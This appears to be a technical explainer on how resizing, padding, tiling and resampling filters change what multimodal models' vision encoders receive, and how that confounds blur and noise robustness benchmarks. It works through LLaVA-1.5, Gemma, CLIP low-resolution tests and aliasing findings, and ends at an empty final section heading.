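# How input resolution, resizing and tiling affect the robustness of multimodal models

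## How a multimodal model turns an image file into tokens

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images. It uses a vision encoder, a network that turns pixels into lists of numbers, and then answers questions about the image in words. Before the image reaches the encoder, preprocessing software resizes it, adds blank borders, or cuts it into squares. These changes determine whether small print is still legible to the model and how much blur or camera noise remains.

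Researchers test the robustness of these models by damaging images and counting the extra wrong answers. A model may fail such a test because its networks handle the damage poorly, or because resizing leaves so little detail that any further damage is too much. To tell which is the cause, we have to follow an image through the steps that turn it into tokens.

### One page, from file to language model

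An A4 page of ordinary print scanned at 200 dots per inch is 1654 pixels wide and 2339 high. A point is 1/72 of an inch, so 10-point type measures 10/72 × 200, or about 28 pixels. That height includes room for the tail of a p. Capitals are about 20 pixels high, and a lowercase e is about 13.

The JPEG or PNG file holds compressed data. Decoding expands it into a grid of source pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. This page has about 11.6 million of these numbers.

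The software then resizes the page to fit the model's input, which for Gemma 3, an open model that Google released in 2025, is 896×896 pixels. The resize ratio, r, is the side length after preprocessing divided by the side length before. For the height of the page, r = 896/2339, or 0.38, so the type shrinks from 28 pixels to 11, and the lowercase e from 13 to 5. Because the page isn't square, the software must either change its proportions or keep its shape and fill the rest of the square with blank pixels, which is called padding. The letters end up the same height either way. The pixels that the encoder receives are called encoder pixels, and there are far fewer of them than source pixels.

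The encoder is usually a vision transformer. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, classifies images very well when it processes them as a sequence of small squares called patches. Patches are typically 14 or 16 pixels a side. For each patch, the encoder outputs a feature vector, which is a list of numbers that describes the patch and, because the network combines information across patches, some of its surroundings.

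*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 divides an image into a 64×64 grid of 14-pixel patches, which gives 4,096 vectors. That is a lot for a language model to process, so the model averages them in 4×4 blocks and keeps 256. Other models merge vectors without averaging them. The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) joins the vectors in each 3×3 neighbourhood end to end, which cuts their number by a factor of nine and leaves the compression to the projector, a small network that converts the vectors to the width the language model uses. The language model processes the resulting visual tokens in one sequence with the tokens of the user's text.

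Each visual token in Gemma 3 covers 56×56 encoder pixels. On the A4 page, this corresponds to an area 146 source pixels high, or more than four lines of single-spaced print.

Some models have no separate encoder. The 12-billion-parameter version in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) still resizes the image, but then puts each square of 48×48 pixels through a single matrix multiplication and feeds the result to the language model.

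### Why shrinking destroys detail

A resizing filter computes each new pixel as a weighted average of source pixels around the matching spot. Filters differ in how many neighbours they take in and how they weight them. (One that takes in too few lets fine detail come back as false, coarser patterns, which is aliasing.)

Even with a good filter, an image needs at least two pixels per cycle to show a repeating pattern, one for the dark stroke and one for the light gap. The three horizontal strokes of a lowercase e repeat about every 6 pixels on the scanned page. At r = 0.38, that leaves 2.3 pixels per cycle, just above the minimum. Below r = 1/3, the strokes and gaps merge into grey, and an e starts to look like an o or a c.

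Once an image has been shrunk, no network can recover the lost detail from the pixels alone. *One Patch Doesn't Fit All* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) represents the resize as a matrix that multiplies the source pixels. For the A4 page at 896×896, the matrix turns 3.87 million values per colour into 0.80 million, so many different pages must give exactly the same small image. A language model can still guess missing letters, such as the o in "inv?ice", and on ordinary text such guesses hide part of the loss.

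In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) printed random five-character codes on plain grey images and looked for the smallest capitals that a model could read half the time. On images 1024 pixels wide, all seven models needed capitals of 6 pixels or less. On images 8000 pixels wide, which most services shrink, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed capitals of 12.0 pixels in the original file, compared with 4.2 on the 1024-pixel images. Vohra and Xu could test the effect of shrinking more directly with Claude, by sending the same image at two size limits, one of which keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the other. If shrinking alone explained the difference, the smallest readable text should differ by the same factor. On the largest images, it differed by a factor of 1.73 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Sonnet.

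The fit is not always that good. On images 4096 pixels wide, the factor was about 1.55. The open model Qwen3.8-27B also needed larger letters on larger images (9.0 pixels instead of 5.4), even when its host did not shrink the images. So shrinking explains much of what these models fail to read, but text in large images seems harder to read even without shrinking.

The effect also appears in questions about real images. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives scores for the same models with at most 1,120 visual tokens per image and with at most 280. Under the report's resizing rule, 10-point type on the A4 page would be 22 pixels high at the larger setting and 11 at the smaller. On InfographicVQA, a test of questions about infographics, the 31-billion-parameter model drops from 92.0 to 82.8, and the version without an encoder drops from 88.4 to 58.7. On MMMU Pro, a test of college-level problems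 with pictures, the 31-billion-parameter model loses only 1.1 points. Resizing alone caused these losses, with no added blur or noise, and it did so mainly where the answer depends on small print.

### Three ways to fit an image to an encoder

**Fixed resolution** was the usual design in the open models of 2023, such as the LLaVA series. The software resizes every image to one size, because the developers reused encoders that others had trained at that size. Each image then produces the same number of tokens, which keeps the model simple and its computation predictable. However, r then depends entirely on the file. A small photograph may stay almost unchanged, while a scanned page loses most of its pixels. *Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as prone to distorting the details needed to read text. Gemma 3, released after 2023, still uses a fixed resolution, but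 at 896 pixels per side rather than the 336 of LLaVA-1.5.

**Dynamic tiling** became common in 2024, with models such as InternVL2.5 and LLaVA-OneVision. The software resizes the image to fit a grid of equal square tiles whose overall shape is close to the image's, and a fixed-size encoder processes each tile separately. *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (2026) lists InternVL2.5's settings as 448×448-pixel tiles, with 1 to 12 tiles per image. If an image has more than one tile, the software adds a thumbnail, a small copy of the whole image. A tile of H×W pixels, divided into P×P-pixel patches that are merged in D×D blocks, yields HW/(D²P²) visual tokens. A 448-pixel tile with 14-pixel patches and 2×2 merging therefore yields 256 tokens.

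On a grid two tiles wide and three high, the type on the A4 page is 16 pixels high. In the thumbnail it is 5 pixels high, which is too small to read but large enough to show where the paragraphs are. The model needs this overview because, as *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) points out, patches in different tiles cannot exchange information inside the encoder. A word that lies across a seam reaches the language model in two halves. Tiling can also enlarge an image, raising r above 1. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) reports that its tiling sometimes greatly enlarged small images.

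**Native resolution** spread through open models in 2025 with Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL, after Qwen2-VL introduced it to the Qwen family in 2024. The encoder takes in the whole image at once at close to its original size, so the number of tokens grows with the image. In the open Meta model described in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), each visual token covers 28×28 encoder pixels, so a 448×448 image produces 256 tokens. Despite the name, these models still shrink images that exceed a limit. Muse Glimmer's limit is 4,096 tokens per image, and the A4 page would need nearly 5,000, so the software shrinks the scan slightly.

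Some models combine features of these designs. Gemma 4 keeps an image's aspect ratio but scales the image up or down to fill a token budget, whatever its original size. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) therefore groups Gemma 4 with the models that use a fixed number of tokens.

For the A4 page, the published settings work out as follows:

| Design | Page after preprocessing (pixels) | r (height) | 10-point type (pixels) | Visual tokens |
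|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed resolution (Gemma 3) | 896×896 | 0.38 | 11 | 256 |
| Dynamic tiling (2×3 grid of 448-pixel tiles) | 896×1344, plus thumbnail | 0.57 | 16 | 1,792 |
| Native resolution (Muse Glimmer) | about 1500×2130 | 0.91 | 25 | about 4,000 |

Much of the advantage of the later designs comes from using more pixels and more tokens, so a fair comparison has to hold both roughly equal. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this in its tests of a small model trained with several kinds of preprocessing. On ScreenSpot-Pro, where the model must find small elements in large screenshots, plain tiling with up to 3,096 tokens scored 5.4. An encoder with native resolution scored 9.2 with up to 2,048 tokens and 17.5 with up to 3,600. On V\*Bench, which asks about small objects in photographs, a more elaborate form of tiling scored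 slightly higher, at 57.1 against 56.0. The training data consisted mostly of screenshots, so the ranking may not carry over to scanned pages. But the increase from 9.2 to 17.5 within one design suggests that the number of pixels matters at least as much as how the software divides them.

### How a corruption benchmark works

A corruption is image damage that no attacker designed, such as blur, noise or heavy compression. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of robustness to corruptions. It applies 15 corruptions from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects) to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large object-recognition dataset. Each corruption has five severity levels, giving 75 damaged versions of the set. The tester records a classifier's error on the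 clean photographs and on every damaged version.

Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's errors over the five levels and divide by those of AlexNet, an older network, so that hard and easy corruptions count alike. They also compute a relative score, for which they first subtract the clean error. From AlexNet to the newer ResNet networks, errors on damaged images fell considerably, but the relative score hardly changed, because the ResNets made fewer errors on clean and damaged images alike and the damage still added about as many. Tests of multimodal models mostly report just clean accuracy, corrupted accuracy and the difference between them. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly on clean images and 68% on blurred ones has dropped 12 percentage points.

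A severity level stands for a setting, such as the width of a blur in pixels, and the effect of that setting depends on the image. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), the forerunner of the 2019 paper, warned that results on 32×32 images do not predict robustness on larger ones. *SwordBench* (2026), which applies ImageNet-C corruptions to newer encoders, leaves out severity 5, the highest level, because the object is often no longer visible.

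For the classifiers of 2019, it made little difference whether a blur was measured in the source image or at the encoder's input. The standard ImageNet-C images are 224 pixels a side, and most classifiers took images of that size, so a source pixel was an encoder pixel. With multimodal models, this no longer holds. Benchmark designers still usually set severity in source pixels, and testers commonly leave each model's own preprocessing in place, as *LMOD+* (2025), a benchmark of eye images, did. That is sensible for finding out how a model will do in use, but a blur 4 pixels wide on the scanned page is 1.5 pixels wide when it reaches Gemma 3's encoder and 3.6 when it reaches Muse Glimmer's.

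Resizing shrinks the letters along with the blur, so the blur covers the same share of each letter in both models, and the first model's test is not necessarily easier. At r = 0.38, however, the resize has already removed most of the fine strokes that the blur would have removed, so the model scores lower on the clean image and has less accuracy to lose. A small drop can then mean that the model is robust, or that it could hardly read the clean page. Resizing also reduces noise, because averaging several source pixels into one cancels part of it before the image reaches the encoder. A published drop in accuracy therefore combines the effects of resizing, padding and tiling with the weaknesses of the networks themselves. How much of the reported sensitivity to degraded images would remain if every encoder received the same damage, applied after preprocessing?

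## LLaVA-1.5 and the fixed 336-pixel encoder

The effects of preprocessing are easiest to follow in a model that brings every image to the same small size. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft released in October 2023, does this by adding a border and then resizing the image. On large images, these steps discard so much detail that added blur may remove little more.

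### From the scanned page to 576 tokens

In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA-1.5 from existing parts. The vision encoder is a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. A small projector connects it to Vicuna, an open language model. The input size is 336×336 pixels because no available CLIP encoder accepted a larger one.

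The released code first pads the image to a square with warm grey, the average colour that CLIP's preprocessing subtracts from every image. It then resizes the square to 336×336 with a bicubic filter, and the encoder divides it into 14×14-pixel patches, 24 per side and 576 in all. The projector turns each patch's vector into one visual token, so the language model receives 576 visual tokens for any image.

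The A4 page is 2339 pixels high, so its padded square is 2339 pixels a side and r is 336/2339, or about 1/7. The 10-point type shrinks from 28 pixels to 4, the capitals from 20 to 3, and the lowercase e to less than 2. In Vohra and Xu's test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed capitals of 4.2 pixels. The strokes of the e repeat every 0.9 pixels, but the encoder needs at least 2 pixels per repeat to show them. By that rule, strokes stay separate only in type of about 23 points or more, so LLaVA-1.5 can at best read the headline of such a page, even without added corruption.

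Each token covers 97 source pixels of the page's height, which is nearly three lines of print. A quarter of the tokens, 144 of the 576, cover nothing but border. (Padding can also cause errors of its own, as the LLaVA-UHD experiments found.)

The encoder's input also depends on which copy of the model a tester downloads. In *image processing is different from the github version*, the user enhaoz reported that the copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, cropped images to a square without padding them first and gave different answers from the original. Hugging Face's *LLaVa* documentation tells users to switch padding on to match the original outputs. With cropping, the shorter side of the page becomes 336 pixels, so r rises to 0.20 and the type is 6 pixels high. But the crop removes 29% of the page, split equally between the top and bottom. A question about the letterhead would then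 fail because the letterhead had been cropped out, not because of the encoder. Two robustness studies of LLaVA-1.5 are only comparable if both used the same padding setting.

### What larger inputs changed

Questions about photographs depend much less on input size. When Liu and colleagues raised the input from 224 to 336 pixels, the score on GQA, a test about objects and their relations, rose from 50.3 to 51.4. The score on MME, a set of yes/no questions about images, rose from 1426.5 to 1450, and the score on MM-Vet, which tests open conversation about images, fell from 30.8 to 30.3. Training the final model took about twice as long as training the original LLaVA, which they attributed to the larger input.

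LLaVA-1.5-HD, a variant of the model, cuts the image into as many as six tiles of 224 pixels and adds a thumbnail. With the 13-billion-parameter language model, it scored 3.9 points higher than the 336-pixel model on VizWiz, which uses questions from visually impaired people about their own photographs, and 3.3 points higher on MM-Vet. It scored slightly lower on ScienceQA and MME. It still could not read the A4 page, because its largest grid is 448×672 pixels, which leaves 10-point type less than 8 pixels high and the strokes of an e 1.6 pixels apart.

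On TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, the variant gained only 1.2 points, from 61.3 to 62.5. Liu and colleagues mention that the model has to both identify the characters in the image and process the noisy output of a separate text-recognition program. Where that output is correct, the model can copy a word without being able to make it out in the image. LLaVA-1.5's TextVQA score is therefore a poor guide to the smallest print its encoder can resolve.

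At 448 pixels, the model also invented far fewer details when asked for a long description. Liu and colleagues suggest that training had encouraged the inventions, because a model learns to state details it cannot see if the example answers mention details too small for its encoder. Such a model may give a fluent but wrong answer about print that resizing has made illegible, and a tester could not tell from the answer alone that resizing caused the error.

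The prompt also affects accuracy. Some VizWiz questions are unanswerable because the photograph does not show enough. When Liu and colleagues told LLaVA-1.5 to reply "Unanswerable" in such cases, its accuracy on these questions rose from 11.1% to 67.8%. If a benchmark scores refusals differently from wrong guesses, its results on the same blurred images could therefore differ considerably depending on the prompt.

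### How shrinking hides blur and noise

Suppose a tester blurs an image with a Gaussian filter before the model's software resizes it. The filter spreads the light of each source pixel over its neighbours in a bell curve with a standard deviation of s pixels, which we can call the width of the blur. The resize multiplies every distance in the image by r, so this width becomes r·s encoder pixels. The resizing filter also spreads light, by a width f, measured in encoder pixels. When one spread follows another, their variances add, as they do for two independent random steps. The total width at the encoder is therefore

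width ≈ √((r·s)² + f²)

For a filter that takes the plain average of the area under each new pixel, f is 1/√12, or 0.29. At r = 1/7, a 3-pixel blur contributes 3/7, or 0.43 encoder pixels, and the total is 0.52, compared with 0.29 without the blur. If the encoder receives the image at its original size, r is 1, there is no resizing filter, and the blur stays 3 pixels wide.

Noise follows a simpler rule. Take pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and add independent random noise with standard deviation n to each. The average of N such values has a standard deviation of n/√N. A resize by r averages 1/r² source pixels into each new one, and the square root of 1/r² is 1/r, so

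noise ≈ r·n

Noise of 0.10 stays at 0.10 when r = 1 but falls to about 0.014 when r = 1/7, because each encoder pixel then averages 49 source pixels.

| Image and model | r | 3-pixel blur at the encoder (pixels) | Noise of 0.10 at the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4 page, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.014 |
| A4 page, Gemma 3 | 0.38 | 1.2 | 0.038 |
| 640×480 photograph, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.53 | 1.6 | 0.053 |
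| Any image, no resize | 1 | 3.0 | 0.10 |

The same severity setting is therefore about a third as strong on a large scan as on a small photograph by the time the image reaches LLaVA-1.5. Severity tables specified in source pixels, such as VLM-RobustBench's, do not correct for this.

Both rules rest on assumptions. The blur has to be the same across the whole image, and the resizing filter has to use all the source pixels that each new pixel covers, because a filter that samples only a few of them lets most of the noise through. LLaVA's bicubic filter weights the pixels unevenly, so its exact figures differ somewhat from those in the table. The noise also has to be independent from one pixel to the next. JPEG artefacts and noise that a camera has already smoothed don't meet this condition, so they shrink less. Finally, the noise must not push values past black or white, but on white paper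 it does. The software clips values above 1, so noise of 0.10 darkens the paper by about 0.04 on average, and averaging pixels can't reverse that.

The smaller numbers should be interpreted differently for noise and for blur. Averaging removes noise, so any object large enough to remain visible after the resize reaches the encoder with less noise. A model that works at full size has the same information and could average the noise away inside its network, but only if it has learned to during training.

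Resizing, however, shrinks blur and the scene together, so the effect of blur depends on how much contrast it removes from a given detail. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of s source pixels leaves a fraction exp(−2π²s²/p²) of the contrast in a pattern that repeats every p source pixels. A 3-pixel blur leaves less than 1% of the contrast in the strokes of a 10-point e, which repeat every 6 pixels, so it makes ordinary print unreadable at any input resolution. The same blur leaves 73% in a 40-point heading, whose strokes are 24 pixels apart.

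At r = 1/7, the encoder only receives patterns that repeat every 14 source pixels or more. The 3-pixel blur does some harm by weakening these patterns, though they keep at least 40% of their contrast. Most of the detail it destroys is finer than 14 pixels, which the resize removes anyway.

Consider a hypothetical test with 40 questions about 40-point headings and 60 about 10-point text, taken by two models that answer correctly whenever the letters are legible in their input. The model that receives the page at full size gets 100 right on clean pages and 40 on blurred ones. The model with the 336-pixel encoder gets 40 right on both. A table that lists only the drop in score would show 60 points for the first model and none for the second, making the fixed encoder look perfectly robust to blur although it never scores higher than the other model. The contrast would be weaker in practice, because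 real models guess and real images contain detail of many sizes.

### Tests of CLIP-type models on tiny images

In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) tested 66 versions of 10 CLIP-type models, the family that includes LLaVA-1.5's encoder, on low-resolution images from 15 datasets. Unlike LLaVA-1.5, these models have no language model to answer questions. They classify an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest. Pathak and colleagues shrank each image to 128, 64, 32 or 16 pixels a side with a bicubic filter, then let the model's own preprocessing enlarge it to the usual input size, such as 224 or 336. They added no other damage, so the test isolates the loss of detail.

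Accuracy fell little until the images became very small. EVA-02-CLIP-B/16, one of the more robust models for its size, averaged 69.6% on images at its full input size of 224 pixels and 68.8% at 128. Its accuracy fell to 65.2% at 64, 53.5% at 32 and 28.1% at 16. Recognising the main object in a photograph evidently takes far fewer pixels than reading a page, which helps explain why LLaVA-1.5 gained so little on GQA from its larger input.

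To compare models, Pathak and colleagues started from a common measure of robustness, accuracy on small images divided by accuracy on full-size ones. They found that it overstates the robustness of weak models. On a set of 100 aircraft types, one version of the ALBEF model scored 2.7% at full size and 1% at 16 pixels. Random guessing would also score 1%, yet the ratio gives a robustness of 37%, among the highest on that set. Their corrected measure multiplies the ratio by a factor that approaches zero as full-size accuracy approaches chance. By their formula, ALBEF's 37% becomes about 2%.

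Models with larger inputs, such as 336 pixels, were generally less robust than their 224-pixel counterparts. Pathak and colleagues think the extra enlargement is probably the cause, though their comparison does not isolate it. Enlarging a 16-pixel image to 224 pixels makes each source pixel 14 pixels wide, and enlarging it to 336 makes each one 21 pixels wide. At 336, a 14-pixel patch covers less than one source pixel, so the encoder receives large smooth areas unlike the photographs it trained on.

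This result applies to files smaller than the encoder's input, where r is above 1. In the test, both encoders received the same 16×16 pixels of information, so the larger input could only add interpolation. On a scanned page, the larger input preserves detail that the smaller one would lose, so the result does not mean that a 336-pixel encoder is worse for documents.

Fine-tuned versions of ALBEF and BLIP, another image–text model, were also less robust, mainly on satellite images and aircraft. Neither is a multimodal model like LLaVA, so this is only weak evidence that fine-tuning would make such models less robust. Larger networks generally did better, and the quality of the training data mattered more than its quantity. Models trained on DataComp-1B usually beat those trained on LAION-2B, although DataComp-1B has over 500 million fewer image–text pairs.

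The study's last experiment was the most useful for separating the effect of lost detail from that of weak networks. Pathak and colleagues froze the models and trained a small set of extra vectors, added to the patch vectors before each layer, to make a small image produce nearly the same output as its full-size original. This raised the average accuracy of MetaCLIP-ViT-B/16 on 16-pixel images from 23.4% to 30.2%, but lowered it by 1.5 points on full-size images. Because the pixels were unchanged, about 7 of the 46 points that MetaCLIP had lost through shrinking came from the network's handling of small images. EVA gained only about 3 points. Other training might recover more, so these figures are a lower limit on the network's share of the loss.

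Pathak and colleagues ran five super-resolution programs, which enlarge an image and invent plausible detail, on the 16-pixel images before passing them to EVA. All five lowered EVA's accuracy, from 25.0% without super-resolution to 20.9% with the best program and 8.8% with the worst.

### Which tasks prefer which input size

If LLaVA-1.5 is limited by missing detail, a larger input should help most on tasks that depend on small details. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Resolution Optimization for Visual Large Language Models*, tested the 7-billion-parameter version on eight tasks at five input sizes from 224 to 672 pixels. The 336-pixel encoder had learned position codes for a 24×24 grid of patches, so they stretched these codes to fit the larger grids. They then trained the codes, the projector and a small add-on to the language model for each new size.

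Scores on every task peaked between the lowest and highest resolutions tested. ScienceQA and VizWiz peaked at 336 pixels. TextVQA, GQA and VQAv2 (a large set of questions about photographs) peaked at 448. OKVQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, peaked at 560, as did the English and Chinese versions of MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test.

| Input size (pixels) | VizWiz | TextVQA | OKVQA | MMBench |
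|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 49.81 | 54.35 | 46.60 | 64.86 |
| 336 | 50.39 | 58.25 | 47.95 | 64.60 |
| 448 | 49.67 | 60.25 | 47.60 | 64.18 |
| 560 | 47.61 | 58.86 | 50.86 | 67.70 |
| 672 | 46.63 | 56.98 | 50.72 | 65.72 |

The best size in the table, 448 pixels, partly reflects how far brief training can adapt an encoder built for 336 pixels, so it doesn't show that 448 pixels is enough for reading. At 672 pixels the image has four times as many pixels as at 336, yet the TextVQA score is lower. The letters cannot have become harder to see, so the loss must arise inside the model. Luo and colleagues attribute it to poor adaptation to the new size and the large number of irrelevant tokens. Their other results support the first explanation. When they moved the model to 448 pixels without further training, scores fell on all six tasks they checked, with TextVQA dropping from 58.25 to 56.61. Training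 only the position codes lowered it further, to 53.44.

The extra training accounts for some of the gains, because the 336-pixel scores in the table come from the original model, which did not have it. When Luo and colleagues gave that model the same training at 336 pixels, its GQA score rose from 61.98 to 63.33, so the move to 448 pixels added only half a point. On TextVQA, the move still added about 2 points. The benefit of more pixels is therefore clearest on the task that involves reading, even though the text-recognition output in LLaVA's usual TextVQA prompts may hide part of it. Luo and colleagues probably used those prompts, since their TextVQA score for the original model matches the 58.2 that Liu and colleagues reported.

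Blind people took the photographs in VizWiz, and many are blurred or badly framed. A blurred photograph has little fine detail for a larger input to preserve, which would explain why scores on VizWiz did not improve above 336 pixels. But Luo and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the same was true of scores on ScienceQA, which has no such photographs.

To avoid training a model at every size, they also proposed a formula for the best one:

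size = 336 × (1 + k·C·V)

C measures how complex the task's images are, and V is the relative change in the model's uncertainty when its input grows. The constant k was set to 34 using three tasks. For TextVQA, C·V is 0.0142, which gives 498 pixels, rounded down to 448, the nearest size tested. The formula also picked the best size for the five tasks not used to set k. This is a modest test, with only five tasks and three candidate sizes, and the formula gives one size for a whole task.

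Their own example shows why that is too coarse. When asked what a sheet in a kitchen photograph was made of, the model answered correctly at both 336 and 448 pixels. When asked whether there were stoves near the freezer in the same photograph, it answered correctly only at 448. *CARES*, by Kimhi, Shabtay and colleagues, goes further by using a small model to predict from the image and question together the lowest resolution needed. Another remedy is to crop and enlarge the relevant part of the image, as the models tested on HR-Bench do.

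### Where the fixed size survives

Kimhi and colleagues describe native or high resolution as common practice in large multimodal models, and newer open models rarely resize every image to the same size. Gemma 3 is the main exception among well-known models. Google's *Vision understanding* guide says that Gemma 3's successor, Gemma 4, supports variable resolution.

Meta's Llama 4 also uses 336-pixel squares, the input size of LLaVA-1.5, but it splits a large image into several of them. The documentation for MaxText, a library for training language models, gives the example of a 536×640-pixel image. The software fits the image to a 672×672 canvas, cuts the canvas into four 336-pixel tiles, and adds a thumbnail of the same size as a tile.

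Researchers also still use LLaVA-1.5 to test new methods. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) presents a new way to pass features from the encoder to the language model, and tests it on LLaVA-1.5 at 336×336 pixels and on a newer model. Such experiments can show whether a method makes better use of the encoder's input.

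## Resizing filters and what they add or remove

Shrinking an image reduces noise from n to r·n when the filter averages every source pixel, but some widely used software skips most of them. Two programs can therefore shrink the same photograph to the same size but pass different amounts of noise to the encoder. Skipping pixels can also create patterns that weren't in the photograph.

### How many pixels each filter uses

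At r = 1/8, slightly below LLaVA-1.5's ratio for the A4 page, each encoder pixel covers an 8×8 block of 64 source pixels. A nearest-neighbour filter copies one pixel from the middle of the block and discards the other 63. An area filter, or box filter, takes the plain average of all 64.

Bilinear interpolation estimates the brightness at a point between pixels by averaging the 2×2 pixels around it, with more weight on the closer ones. This works well for enlarging an image, but when shrinking one to r = 1/8, it uses only 4 of every 64 source pixels. Bicubic interpolation weights 4×4 pixels along a curve, so it uses 16 of the 64.

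Antialiasing fixes this by widening the filter as the image shrinks. A bilinear filter that spans 2 pixels at full size spans 16 at r = 1/8, so each encoder pixel becomes a weighted average of 16×16 source pixels, some of them from neighbouring blocks. Pillow's *Concepts*, part of the documentation for Python's standard imaging library, describes this method for bilinear and bicubic resizing. For other operations, such as rotation, Pillow uses only 2×2 source pixels for bilinear and 4×4 for bicubic.

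The table gives calculated results at r = 1/8 for independent noise of 0.10 and for fine lines that repeat every 6 source pixels, like the strokes of a 10-point e. The lines are too fine for the small image to reproduce, so a good filter should turn them into even grey.

| Filter | Source pixels used | Noise left | Contrast left in the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 0.10 | 100% |
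| Bilinear, no antialiasing | 4 | 0.05 | 87% |
| Bicubic, no antialiasing | 16 | 0.06–0.07 | about 100% |
| Area | 64 | 0.013 | 22% |
| Bilinear, antialiased | 256 | 0.008 | 4% |
| Bicubic, antialiased | 1,024 | 0.010 | under 1% |

Bicubic interpolation without antialiasing lets through more noise than bilinear, although it uses more pixels. It puts most of its weight on the middle four pixels and gives most of the others small negative weights. Negative weights sharpen an image but can leave a thin halo beside a strong edge.

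Any contrast that remains in the lines does harm, because the lines now appear at the wrong spacing. Encoder pixels are 8 source pixels apart and the pattern repeats every 6, so each encoder pixel falls 1⅓ cycles further along the pattern than the last. A whole cycle doesn't change the brightness, so the pattern seems to advance by a third of a cycle per encoder pixel. The encoder therefore receives stripes 3 encoder pixels apart, or 24 source pixels, which is the spacing of the strokes in a 40-point heading on the A4 page.

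In corruption tests, noise of the same severity is eight times as strong after nearest-neighbour resizing as after area resizing, so a model may look fragile only because of the software that resizes its input. A 3-pixel blur, by contrast, removes the 6-pixel lines and with them the false stripes that a filter without antialiasing would make. The blurred image could then be easier for the model than the clean one, at least when the question depends on large shapes.

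### What Parmar and colleagues measured

Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, measured how much these differences matter to a neural network. They studied the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. To calculate it, software resizes both sets of images to 299×299 pixels and passes them through Inception, an image classifier. It then compares the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the classifier's feature vectors for the two sets:

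FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two identical sets have a distance of 0.

Parmar and colleagues shrank 1024×1024 photographs of faces with Pillow's antialiased bicubic filter, then shrank the same photographs with other methods. They measured the distance between the Pillow versions and those from each other method, which could come only from the resizing. They also compared the Pillow versions with faces from StyleGAN2, an image generator, resized by each method.

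| Method for the second set | FID, same photographs | FID, generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Pillow, bicubic | 0 | 2.98 |
| Pillow, bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 |
| Nearest-neighbour | 7.43 | 10.67 |

Resizing with PyTorch or TensorFlow alone created a larger distance between copies of the same photographs than there was between StyleGAN2's faces and real ones. The scores of recent generators on these faces usually differed by less than 1 point. Antialiasing mattered much more than the type of filter, as Pillow's bilinear and bicubic versions were only 0.64 apart. At the time, OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch produced aliasing with their default settings, while Pillow did not.

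When the same method resized both sets, StyleGAN2's scores were much closer: 2.98 with Pillow's bicubic filter, 2.75 with PyTorch and 2.68 with nearest-neighbour. The lower scores do not mean better faces. Parmar and colleagues think the antialiased images make the measure more sensitive to real differences. The choice of method could still change which model, or which stage of training, scored best.

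They also found that shrinking images hides compression damage. Saving 256-pixel faces as JPEGs at Pillow's default quality gave an FID of about 21 against the uncompressed versions, although the two looked nearly the same. The effect was weaker at 512 pixels, where resizing to 299 pixels shrinks the image and removes some of the artefacts.

These figures do not measure accuracy, because Inception's features can shift without changing its answer. Inception is also an older network than the encoders in multimodal models. Still, the study shows that resizing software can change a network's features by more than the differences researchers want to measure.

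### Today's defaults

Some of the defaults have changed since 2021. According to PyTorch's *Resize* documentation, torchvision, PyTorch's image library, has applied antialiasing by default to bilinear and bicubic resizing since version 0.17. Earlier versions antialiased images opened with Pillow by default, but not images already converted to tensors, PyTorch's array format. Moving the resize after the conversion was therefore enough to introduce aliasing.

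Pillow has antialiased all its convolution-based filters since version 2.7.0, long before Parmar and colleagues' tests. Its nearest-neighbour filter still uses only one input pixel for each output pixel.

OpenCV is the main exception. Its *Geometric Image Transformations* documentation lists bilinear interpolation as the default for the resize function, which has no separate antialiasing setting. The documentation recommends the area filter for shrinking, but the programmer has to choose it. A tester who shrinks images with the default may therefore alias them before the model's own software processes them.

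Many testers load open models through Hugging Face's Transformers library, which long had "slow" image processors built on Pillow and "fast" ones built on torchvision. According to Hugging Face's *Image processors* guide, torchvision is the default for most models in version 5.12 and the only option for newer ones. The torchvision processors can be up to 33 times faster on batches of tensors. The Pillow versions remain for older models, partly so that users can reproduce the original numerical outputs exactly.

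With torchvision's current default, both versions antialias, so the remaining differences should be small, based on the FID tests, but they are not always zero. Four older models, Chameleon, Flava, Idefics3 and SmolVLM, use a Lanczos filter, which is wider than a bicubic filter and has Pillow's highest quality rating for shrinking. Versions of torchvision before 0.27 cannot apply it to tensors. According to Hugging Face's *Image Processor* reference, Transformers then uses Pillow for these models, but switches to a bicubic filter if the user explicitly selects torchvision. The same model can therefore receive slightly different pixels on two computers.

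### The missing test on multimodal models

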